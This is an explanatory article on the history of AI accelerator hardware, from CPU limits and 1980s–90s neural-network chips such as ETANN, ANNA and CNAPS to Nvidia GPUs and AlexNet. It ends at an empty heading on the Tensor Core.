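# The history of machine-learning hardware: why specialised AI chips rose and what they imply for compute trends

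## What neural networks need from a chip, and why ordinary processors fell short

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed or adapted mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. The class includes Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing images, and custom chips that large users commission for their own workloads, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium series. Engineers built neural-network chips as early as the 1980s, but the market stayed small until the 2010s. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

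Neural networks suit specialised hardware because nearly all of their computation is a single operation, multiplying large matrices. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server, performs that operation inefficiently. For decades this hardly mattered because each new CPU was much faster than the last. That improvement slowed sharply a few years before demand for neural networks began to grow rapidly.

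### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function is max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. Here is a layer with three neurons and the input (4, 1, 2):

| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Output |
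|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1×4 + 2×1 + 0×2 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0, 1, −3 | 0×4 + 1×1 − 3×2 = −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 2×4 + 0×1 + 1×2 = 10 | 10 |

The weights form a 3×3 matrix W, the input is a vector x, and the column of sums is the product Wx. Computing it takes nine multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition to a running total), usually counted as 18 operations. The nonlinear function adds only three more steps, and the imbalance grows with the size of the layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs 16.8 million multiply-adds but applies the nonlinear function 4,096 times. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind current language models, as likewise a sequence of matrix multiplications with small element-by-element steps in between.

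Training sets the weights. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights slightly. This repeats until the network is accurate enough. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs without changing the weights. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, but training has to store intermediate results for the backward pass and usually needs more precise numbers.

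A FLOP is one floating-point operation, while FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Peake estimates that training a frontier model takes around 10^25 multiply-adds, or 2×10^25 FLOP, since each multiply-add is two operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 630 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need 23 days.

### Where a CPU's area and energy go

A CPU has to be able to run any program. Most programs branch constantly, with the next step depending on the last result, and they fetch data from hard-to-predict addresses. CPU designers therefore devoted much of the chip to handling unpredictability. Caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, hold copies of recently used data. Branch predictors guess which way a program will turn, so the processor can start later instructions before it finishes earlier ones. Other circuits reorder instructions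 and discard work done after a wrong guess.

A processor has to guess the outcomes of branches very accurately. John Hennessy gives the example of a processor that starts four instructions per clock cycle and passes each through 15 stages. Up to 60 instructions are then in progress, about 15 of them branches. For all 15 guesses to be right 90% of the time, each must be right more than 99% of the time. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, reports that in a core of Intel's Skylake CPU, caches take up 33% of the area, control circuits take up 30%, and the units that do the computing take up 21%.

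A neural-network layer needs very little of this machinery, because the sizes of its matrices determine the order of the multiply-adds and the location of every number before the computation starts.

The CPU's disadvantage is even greater in energy than in area. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, gave figures for the energy used by chip operations in a 2014 keynote that chip designers have cited ever since. The table combines Hennessy's tabulation of those figures with the keynote's figure for the energy used by a whole instruction, which the lecture slides *Domain Specific Accelerators* reproduce. All the figures are for a manufacturing process with 45-nanometre features. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

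| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Multiple of an 8-bit add |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 1 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 3 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiply | 3.7 | 120 |
| Read from the registers | 6 | 200 |
| Read from the nearest cache | 10 | 330 |
| Complete add instruction on a CPU | 70 | 2,300 |
| Read from off-chip memory (DRAM) | 1,300–2,600 | 43,000–87,000 |

An add instruction uses 70 pJ. Fetching the instruction from its cache takes 25 pJ, reading the registers takes 6 pJ, and control takes nearly all the rest. The addition itself takes less than 1 pJ. The share of energy that goes to arithmetic is only a little higher for a harder operation. In Hennessy's breakdown of a 32-bit multiplication, the multiplier accounts for 8% of the energy.

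These proportions depend on the processor. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (William Dally, Yatish Turakhia and Song Han, 2020) puts the overhead above 90% of the energy in a simple processor that executes instructions in order, and above 99.9% in a modern one that reorders instructions and executes some before knowing whether they will be needed. Using a simpler processor therefore reduces the overhead, but it still takes most of the energy. In a small embedded processor, the kind inside household devices, arithmetic took 6% of the energy, supplying instructions 42% and supplying data 28%, according to lecture slides from MIT (2023).

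Newer manufacturing has reduced the energy needed for both arithmetic and memory access, but reading a number from DRAM still takes hundreds of times more energy than operating on it. At 45 nanometres, reading a 16-bit number from DRAM took 640 pJ, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016). That is about 580 times Horowitz's 1.1 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 5 pJ for each bit read from DRAM, or 80 pJ for a 16-bit number, which is about 530 times as much as the operation. The comparison between dates is rough because the estimates come from different sources, but at both dates an efficient chip has to perform many operations per instruction and use each number it reads many times.

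### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the end of free speed

Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. It describes only the number of transistors. Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out in 1974, explains why the extra transistors did not overheat the chip.

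The power of a switching circuit is roughly f × C × V², where f is the clock frequency, C the capacitance (the charge a circuit holds per volt) and V the voltage. Suppose a new manufacturing generation shrinks every length to 0.7 times its former value. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its former value, and if the designer lowers the voltage by the same factor, the energy of one switching event falls to 0.7³, or about a third, of what it was. The smaller transistors can also switch 1.4 times as fast. Each one then draws half as much power, so a chip with twice as many gives off the same heat while doing nearly three times the work.

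Voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to turn on, and lowering the threshold lets more current leak through transistors that should be off. This leakage depends on temperature, which does not shrink along with the transistor. Horowitz concluded in *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS* that energy per operation would fall only slowly from then on. Without a lower voltage, the same shrink cuts switching energy to 0.7 of its previous value instead of a third. Twice as many transistors then give off 1.4 times the heat at the old clock speed, and twice the heat at the faster one.

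Norman Jouppi, a lead designer of Google's TPUs, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014) reports that Horowitz also placed the power limit in the mid-2000s, at around 100 watts for desktop and server processors. Moore's law continued, although the gap between Intel's manufacturing generations grew from about 24 months to about 30 after 2010. Designers therefore kept getting more transistors but had no extra power to run them.

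The industry first responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, but this ran into the same limit. Hennessy estimated that a budget of 180 watts would run only 46 of the 64 cores on a 7-nanometre chip. Many programs could not have used all 64 anyway. If 1% of a program has to run one step at a time, 64 cores speed it up by at most 1/(0.01 + 0.99/64), or about 39 times.

Hennessy and Patterson centred their 2018 Turing Lecture on the slowdown. According to Peake's account of the lecture, the speed of a single processor grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year by 2018. The abstract in CRA Bulletin's *The Past is Prologue* gives 60% for the earlier rate, which matches the doubling every 18 months in Patterson's abstract in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. This discrepancy is small compared with the slowdown, since speed doubles in 20 months at 52%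 a year but takes 23 years to double at 3%.

The textbook chapter *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019) proposes processors that handle a narrow range of tasks very efficiently and leave everything else to a CPU. It argues that small changes to existing cores might gain 10%, whereas a tenfold gain requires raising the number of arithmetic operations per instruction from one to hundreds. In such a processor, one instruction can drive many arithmetic units in lockstep, which removes most of the control circuitry. Software can place data directly in on-chip memory instead of relying on caches to predict what a program will need. Using numbers with fewer bits shrinks the arithmetic units and reduces the traffic between them and memory.

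Building such chips has several drawbacks. The design cost is the same whether a company makes a thousand chips or a million, and according to the textbook, a custom chip is unlikely to recover that cost at a thousand. Programmers have to move their software to the new chip, and a new algorithm can make the chip obsolete. Better software can also make an ordinary CPU much faster. Hennessy gives the example of a Python matrix multiplication that ran about 63,000 times faster on an 18-core Intel processor after programmers rewrote it in a faster language, spread the work across the cores, rearranged its use of memory and used the CPU's parallel instructions. But programmers can make that improvement only once, and large users of neural networks already had tuned code. Low volume is also less of a problem for neural-network chips, because the same matrix arithmetic is used in speech, vision,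 translation and search.

### The roofline: when memory sets the speed

Adding arithmetic units to a chip speeds it up only if memory can supply them with numbers. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009, puts this into one formula:

**attainable rate = min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. If a program's intensity is below the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, the program is memory-bound, which means that bandwidth limits its speed. Above that threshold the program is compute-bound, and the arithmetic units limit its speed.

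A hypothetical chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and move 4 trillion bytes per second from memory must do at least 250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, stored at two bytes per number, by one vector takes 33.6 million operations and moves 33.6 million bytes, nearly all of them weights, or about one operation per byte. The arithmetic units could finish in 0.03 microseconds, but the weights take 8.4 microseconds to arrive.

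The chip can process input vectors in groups, called batches, that share the same weights. It reads each weight once and uses it for every vector in the batch.

| Vectors in the batch | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Attainable share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million | 34 million | 1 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 1.1 billion | 34 million | 31 | 13% |
| 256 | 8.6 billion | 38 million | 228 | 91% |
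| 512 | 17.2 billion | 42 million | 410 | 100% |

From the first row to the last, the amount of computation grows 512-fold, while memory traffic grows by a quarter. The performance figures are upper limits because the formula assumes the chip overlaps reading and computing perfectly and fetches each number only once.

Training falls into the lower rows, because thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) pass through each layer together. So does the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. When the model writes its answer, however, it produces one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so a single user's request is a matrix times one vector at every step. Operators recover some intensity by grouping many users' requests into batches. Peake notes that this gain is limited, because the model also has to read a separate store of intermediate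 results for each user, and that store grows with the length of the conversation. Waiting to fill a batch also delays the answer. Two chips with the same peak rate can therefore perform very differently on the same model, and the better chip for training may be the worse one for inference.

### Number formats

Storing numbers in half as many bits halves the memory traffic and reduces the circuitry and energy needed for arithmetic. Floating-point formats store a number in scientific notation, using a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. Adding exponent bits widens the range of numbers a format can represent, while adding fraction bits makes them more precise.

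| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (two variants) | 8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 448 or 57,344 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 127 |

Neural networks work well with few significant digits, but they need a wide range of values. Some quantities in training are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. BF16 originated in Google's software, which saved space by storing only the upper half of each FP32 number. This kept FP32's full range but left fewer significant digits. According to Jouppi, the TPU designers then built the format into hardware. The chip multiplies BF16 numbers and adds the products in FP32 so that small terms are not lost in a long sum. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of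 significant digits it handles, so a BF16 multiplier is much smaller than an FP32 one.

Inference can often use integers. A step called quantisation maps the weights onto a small set of whole numbers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, multiplying by 127 and rounding turns 0.5 into 64, which the chip converts back to 0.504. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an addition can take a thirteenth of the energy, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's paper on its first TPU.

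As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits per value doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. The shift also makes chips harder to compare, because a peak rate in FP4 is not equivalent to one in BF16.

### The systolic array

In the 1970s, H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson proposed the systolic array, a grid of multiply-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. A value fetched once from memory is used in many calculations as it moves through the grid.

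For example, to compute the 3×3 layer from the beginning of the section, the chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The top row holds 1, 2 and 0; the middle row holds 0, 1 and −3; and the bottom row holds 2, 0 and 1. The input (4, 1, 2) enters from above, one number per column, with each column starting one step later than the column to its left. Inputs move down and partial sums move right.

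1. The 4 reaches the top-left cell, which computes 1×4 = 4.
2. That sum moves right and meets the input 1, giving 4 + 2×1 = 6. The input 4 has meanwhile moved down to the middle row, where the first cell computes 0×4 = 0.
3. The top row finishes with 6 + 0×2 = 6, the first output. The middle row reaches 0 + 1×1 = 1, and the bottom row starts with 2×4 = 8.
4. The middle row finishes with 1 − 3×2 = −5. The bottom row stays at 8 + 0×1 = 8.
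5. The bottom row finishes with 8 + 1×2 = 10.

The outputs 6, −5 and 10 match the table. A second and third input vector can each follow one step behind the last, and the grid completes all three products in seven steps. If every multiply-add read its own weight and input, the 27 of them would need 54 reads. The grid needs 18, nine for the weights and nine for the inputs, and intermediate sums never go back to memory. In a 256 × 256 grid, the size Google chose for its first TPU, the chip can use each number up to 256 times, and Jouppi estimates that this cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

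The grid takes time to fill and drain. A batch of B vectors takes B + 4 steps on the 3×3 array, so its cells are busy 20% of the time for a single vector, 43% for three and 96% for a hundred. Matrices that do not fit the grid also leave cells idle. A systolic array is therefore excellent at large, regular multiplications but loses much of its advantage on small or irregular ones.

### High-bandwidth memory

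Even with the array and narrower numbers, the chip still has to load the model's weights. The largest models are far too big to fit on a processor, so their weights sit in DRAM next to it. By the roofline formula, the bandwidth of the connection between the two determines the speed of all memory-bound work.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a different package. Manufacturers stack several memory chips, run vertical connections through the stack and mount it right beside the processor, on a base that carries the wiring between them. The short distance leaves room for a thousand or more data wires per stack, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module, and lowers the energy per bit. For accelerators of around 2020, *Domain Specific Accelerators* gives a limit of about 400 gigabytes per second with conventional connections and up to a terabyte per second with memory mounted this way,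 though with less capacity. The extra bandwidth alone makes a chip up to 2.5 times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a single vector.

HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. According to Epoch AI, it was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

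## The neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s

Several companies built neural-network chips about two decades before such chips sold in large numbers. Intel presented an analog one in 1989, and within four years AT&T Bell Labs, Siemens and the Oregon start-up Adaptive Solutions had built others. Some of these chips trained networks hundreds of times faster than a workstation of the time. They still failed to find a lasting market, mainly because ordinary processors improved quickly and few customers needed large neural networks.

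The designers were already trying to reduce memory traffic. In *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks*, Mackie, Graf and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed spreading the arithmetic units among the stored data so that the data would not have to travel far. Dan Hammerstrom, the founder of Adaptive Solutions, explained the need for speed in the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995). A network of 100,000 neurons, each connected to most of the others, has about 10 billion connections, each requiring one weight and one multiply-add. A workstation that handled 10 million connections per second would take about 17 minutes for a single pass through the network.

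### Analog chips: ETANN and ANNA

An analog chip represents a number as a voltage, a current or an electric charge instead of as bits. Intel's analog 80170NX, better known as ETANN (electrically trainable artificial neural network), stored each of its 10,240 weights as charge on an insulated electrode like those in flash memory. The circuit at each weight produced a current that depended on the weight and the input. These currents added up on a shared wire to give a neuron's weighted sum, so the chip needed no digital multipliers or adders. The Computer History Museum considers ETANN the first reasonably sophisticated neural network in silicon.

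Analog circuits are sensitive to temperature and supply voltage, and ETANN was accurate to only about 6 bits. That was enough for some recognition tasks but too coarse for the signals of particle detectors, which vary over a wide range. The low precision also made training difficult, because weight changes smaller than the chip could represent had no effect. Intel sold a system for training ETANN from a PC, with a board that held up to eight of the chips, according to WikiChip.

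Intel then abandoned the analog approach. It worked with the company Nestor to develop the digital Ni1000, which compared each input with up to 1,024 stored patterns and could classify about 32,000 inputs per second. When the chip launched, the trade publication Tech Monitor still described neural networks as little more than a laboratory curiosity. Nestor and its customers used the chip to read forms and postal codes. In one mail-sorting test, it could in theory have classified 143,000 characters per second, but the board could not deliver data that fast. The chip's main circuits measured the distance between an input and a stored pattern, which limited it to one family of networks.

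Bell Labs combined the two approaches in ANNA, a chip that did its arithmetic in analog but exchanged only digital data with the rest of the computer. It held 4,096 weights at a time as charges on capacitors, with 6 bits of precision, and had to refresh them regularly. Neuron inputs and outputs had only 3 bits, or eight levels. A small converter at each weight multiplied the stored charge by the digital input, the resulting currents added up on a wire, and another converter turned the sum back into 3 bits. *An analog neural network processor with programmable topology* (Boser, Sackinger and colleagues, 1991) reports that ANNA performed more than 2,000 multiply-adds at once.

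In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Sackinger, Boser and Jackel paired ANNA with a digital signal processor (DSP), a conventional chip for processing streams of data such as sound. The board handled 30 to 400 million connections per second, 10 to 100 times as many as the DSP alone. It could have run up to ten times faster, but the DSP could not supply instructions and data quickly enough.

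The Bell Labs team used ANNA mainly to read handwritten digits, including ZIP codes. Säckinger, Boser and colleagues reported in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (1992) that a network with 136,000 connections read 1,000 characters per second with an error rate of about 5%, essentially the same as in 32-bit arithmetic. The low precision was a disadvantage when users wanted fewer errors. A recogniser can reject the digits it classifies with the least confidence and leave them to a person. To reduce errors to 1%, the full-precision network had to reject 9.1% of the digits, while ANNA had to reject 13.5%, or 11.5% after retraining.

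### Digital chips: CNAPS and SYNAPSE-1

Adaptive Solutions chose digital circuits for CNAPS because they were more precise and let users change the algorithm in software. The chip had 64 small working processors that all executed the same instruction in each clock cycle. To reduce the cost of manufacturing defects, the company put 80 processors on each chip and switched off the faulty or surplus ones. Each working processor had 4 kilobytes of its own memory and could do one multiply-add per cycle. At 25 million cycles per second, the chip reached 1.6 billion multiply-adds per second with 8-bit inputs and 8- or 16-bit weights, and half that rate with 16-bit inputs. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) reported in *CNAPS* that it used about 4 watts.

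To compute a layer, CNAPS assigned one neuron to each processor and broadcast the inputs one after another. All the processors used each input at the same time, so the 4,096 multiply-adds of a layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons took 64 cycles. Hammerstrom rejected a systolic array as harder to program and inefficient while it filled and drained. He also kept all the weights on the chip, because 64 processors could use 3.2 billion bytes per second, more than affordable external memory could supply. This limited each chip to about 130,000 16-bit weights.

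McCartor, in *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, compared the training speed of eight chips with published figures for other machines:

| Machine | Weight updates per second (millions) |
|---|---|
| Sun 3 workstation | 0.034 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 |
| Connection Machine CM-2, 65,536 processors | 40 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 |
| GF-11 parallel computer | 901 |
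| Eight CNAPS chips | 2,379 |

The comparison is skewed in favour of CNAPS. The CNAPS figure comes from a simulation of the hardware, CNAPS used 16-bit integers while the other machines used floating-point numbers, and the test network's middle layer had 500 neurons, which nearly filled the 512 CNAPS processors. Even so, Hammerstrom later reported that four CNAPS chips trained networks almost 1,000 times faster than a Sun Sparc2 workstation.

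Sharp and Mitsubishi used CNAPS to build prototypes that read about 4,000 printed Japanese characters with more than 99% accuracy, but by 1995 neither company had released a product. US Navy researchers used the chip to process images for missiles, and R2 Technology used it to find suspicious areas in mammograms. Adaptive Solutions also sold the chip on a card that sped up Adobe Photoshop.

Siemens chose a systolic design. Its MA16 chip took 16-bit inputs and produced 47-bit results, according to Beichter, Brüls and colleagues (1993), in *A VLSI array processor for neural network algorithms*. Siemens combined several of these chips in a computer called SYNAPSE-1, intended for search and learning algorithms and early stages of signal processing. A prototype that started running in autumn 1992 handled 5 billion connections per second. It kept its weights in 128 megabytes of separate memory,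 about 500 times the memory capacity of a CNAPS chip, and used each weight several times after fetching it. Hammerstrom considered the Siemens design efficient at weighted sums but less flexible than his own.

### How long a specialised chip keeps its lead

All these chips had to compete with CPUs that became faster every year and ran existing programs without changes. If a specialised chip starts with a given lead and CPUs improve at a constant annual rate g, the lead disappears after

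**years = ln(lead) / ln(1 + g)**

A tenfold lead therefore lasts ln(10)/ln(1.52), or 5.5 years, if CPUs improve by 52% a year. The table also includes the 3% rate from the previous section and a 23% rate for 2003 to 2011, which Cadence, a chip-design software company, gives based on Hennessy and Patterson's data.

| Initial lead | Years at 52% | Years at 23% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 3.3 | 23 |
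| 10 times | 5.5 | 11 | 78 |
| 100 times | 11 | 22 | 156 |
| 1,000 times | 16.5 | 33 | 234 |

Development time shortens the lead further. If a team takes two years to build a chip ten times as fast as the CPUs available when it starts, CPUs that improve by 52% a year will be 2.3 times as fast by the launch. The chip will then be only 4.3 times as fast as a new CPU, and CPUs will catch up in another three and a half years.

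CNAPS's thousandfold advantage in training was of limited use because few customers trained networks all day. The Photoshop card was generally 3 to 10 times faster than a Power Macintosh, and CPUs improving by 52% a year would erase that lead in about three to six years. The gain also depends on how much of an application the chip speeds up. Hammerstrom compared a chip that runs 80% of a job 20 times faster with one that runs 20% of it 1,000 times faster. The first makes the whole job 4.2 times as fast, the second only 1.25 times.

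A company can restore its lead by designing a new chip every few years, but only if it sells enough of them to pay for the design work. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) estimate how many that is in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. In their model, a CPU costs $100, made up of $50 for manufacturing and $50 towards fixed costs, and its owner replaces it after four years. A specialised chip also costs $50 to manufacture, but its buyers must share $30 million in fixed costs. With 167,000 buyers, each chip costs about $230, as much as 9.2 years of CPUs. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, their average speed over those years is about ten times their initial speed, so a specialised chip that starts out ten times as fast as a CPU needs about 167,000 buyers to break even.

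If CPUs improve by 8% a year, the break-even volume for the same chip falls to 27,000. This figure is less realistic, because each chip would cost as much as 46 years of CPUs, and no one uses a chip for that long. The model also uses 2018 costs, so it cannot show how many chips Adaptive Solutions needed to sell, but it does show why slower CPU progress makes a small market more viable.

Programming added to the cost of these chips, an expense customers could avoid by waiting for the next CPU. Users of ANNA could call a few ready-made functions, but to get its full speed they had to write a separate control program for each application. CNAPS programmers had to fit each neuron's weights into 4 kilobytes, decide where to put the binary point in every number, and store some weights twice for the backward pass of training. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting software cost $11 per line,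 or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

Many neural-network users could accept a wait because their networks were small. NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had about 15,000 weights and was trained with 15 passes through roughly 5,000 examples. A single CNAPS chip finished this training in 6 seconds, so a chip ten times faster would have saved the user about five seconds.

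### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost is neural networks before GPUs. In her account, backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, dates from the 1960s. Researchers used it in 1989 to train convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition, but most of the field did not consider deep networks promising until decades later.

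Hooker attributes this delay largely to CPUs, whose narrow connection to memory made large matrix multiplications slow. Many parallel computers of the 1980s suited programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the dominant approach to AI. The neural-network chips suited neural networks, but without a consumer market their makers could not afford to keep improving them. Software added to the delay because the field's preferred languages, Lisp and Prolog, were good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

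She expects specialised chips to make the problem worse. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. However, TPUs later handled large changes in mainstream models.

Hardware was certainly one of the limits on neural networks. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, had about 60 million weights, while eight CNAPS chips could hold about one million. SYNAPSE-1 could have stored AlexNet's weights in 16-bit form, but training the network would have taken more than a year even at the machine's full speed.

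Data was another limit. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no comparable collection existed in the early 1990s. Digit recognition was an exception, since the mail supplied plenty of examples and postal workers corrected the errors. Neural networks were useful for that task on the hardware of the time. Thompson and Spanuth write that interest in neural networks faded because even modest ones were too much for the computers of the day. The Bell Labs digit network is a counterexample, at least for inference, because the DSP, at 3 million connections per second, could have run it about 22 times per second without ANNA.

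Some of the methods needed to train deep networks were also missing. Early networks usually applied a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. During training, the error signal is multiplied by this slope at every layer. With weights of around 1, the signal shrinks to at most 1/4,096 of its original size after six layers, so the early layers barely learn. Faster chips do not fix this, and coarse numbers make it worse, since the smallest step that CNAPS's 16-bit weights could represent was 1/4,096. The function max(0, x) avoids this shrinkage because its slope is 1 for positive inputs, but it became common in deep networks only around 2010.

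The three limits affected one another. Researchers who wait weeks for each result test few new methods and have little reason to collect a million images, so better hardware might have brought the data and methods sooner. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test. The closest thing to a test in her essay is a comparison of two projects. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. CPUs could train such a network once the data and methods were available, but few research groups could afford enough of them.

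## Nvidia's GPUs, from graphics to matrix arithmetic

The makers of neural-network chips in the 1990s sold too few of them to pay for regular new designs. Nvidia sold millions of GPUs to gamers, which paid for faster chips every year or two. Researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks, and in 2017 Nvidia began adding circuits that only multiply matrices.

### How a GPU executes a program

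To draw a moving scene, a graphics chip computes the colours of a million or more pixels dozens of times per second. It runs the same short program for every pixel, and one pixel's colour seldom depends on another's. Designers therefore gave GPUs many simple arithmetic units and much less of the caching and branch-prediction circuitry that takes up much of a CPU. They also gave GPUs a wide connection to memory, because every frame uses a large amount of stored image data. Computing a neural-network layer is similar, since each neuron does the same calculation with its own weights.

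A GPU programmer writes the instructions for a single thread, which usually computes one element of the result, and then starts thousands of threads at once. For a layer with 4,096 neurons and one thread per neuron, an Nvidia GPU works as follows:

1. The program groups the threads into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to a multiprocessor, a cluster of arithmetic units with its own small, fast memory.
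2. The multiprocessor divides its threads into warps of 32, which makes 128 warps for the whole layer. The threads of a warp execute the same instruction together on different data, so the chip fetches one instruction for 32 multiply-adds.
3. When the threads of a warp read neighbouring addresses, the hardware combines their requests. Thirty-two 4-byte numbers then arrive in a single 128-byte transfer.
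4. A read from the card's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles. While one warp waits, the multiprocessor runs others whose data has already arrived.

A CPU relies on caches to shorten waits for memory, whereas a GPU runs other threads during those waits. To do this, it has to keep the registers of every waiting thread on the chip. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, can hold 163,840 threads at once. It has 20 megabytes of registers and only 6 megabytes of the cache that all its multiprocessors share, according to NVIDIA's *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU*.

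GPUs slow down on programs that branch. If half the threads in a warp take one path and half take the other, the warp executes the two paths in turn, and half the units sit idle during each. The multiply-adds in a neural network contain no such branches.

Early users had to express their calculations as graphics, storing numbers as images and writing arithmetic as pixel colouring. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for writing GPU programs in an extended version of the C language. Any recent Nvidia gaming card could run these programs.

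### Raina's speed-ups and AlexNet

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford reported the first large test of CUDA for deep networks. They trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. The published networks they surveyed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and the researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million.

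Their card, a GeForce GTX 280, had 240 arithmetic units in 30 multiprocessors. It could read about 100 gigabytes per second from its main memory and about ten times as much from the small memories inside the multiprocessors. The connection to the rest of the PC was much slower, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. They compared the card with the same PC's dual-core CPU, which ran a highly tuned matrix library. The table shows how long each took to process a million examples for a single layer.

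| Weights (millions) | CPU (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speed-up | CPU seconds per million weights | GPU seconds per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 843 | 65 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 712 | 44 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 2,539 | 37 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 2,781 | 38 |

The paper attributes the higher speed-ups to the larger matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. The last two columns suggest that the speed-ups rose mostly because the CPU slowed down. Between the second row and the last, the GPU's time per weight fell by 13%, while the CPU's nearly quadrupled. If the CPU had kept its earlier pace, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast instead of 73.

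The gain was also smaller for other models. A network that connected each neuron to only a small patch of the image used many small matrices, and the GPU trained it about 10 times as fast as the CPU. The GPU sped up sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, by a factor of 5 to 15. Even so, hardware that any research group could buy cut the time to train a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

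Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which had cost $500 each at launch. The network was too large to train in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and made 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The Toronto entry, which averaged the predictions of several such networks, missed 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed 26.2%.

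AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify one image and roughly three times as many to train on it, so its full training took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The two cards would have finished in 1.7 days at their combined peak rate, so the actual training time implies a utilisation of around 30%. At its peak of about 14 billion operations per second, the dual-core CPU in the Stanford test would have needed about a year.

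The GTX 580 had no hardware specific to neural networks. The data-centre GPUs that followed improved steadily but not dramatically, with peak FP32 rates rising from 5 trillion operations per second on the K40 to 10.6 trillion on the P100 of 2016. Peake calls the P100 the first GPU designed explicitly for deep learning, because it added high-bandwidth memory, fast links between GPUs and FP16 arithmetic at twice the FP32 rate. The P100 still did all its arithmetic in general-purpose units.

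### The Tensor Core

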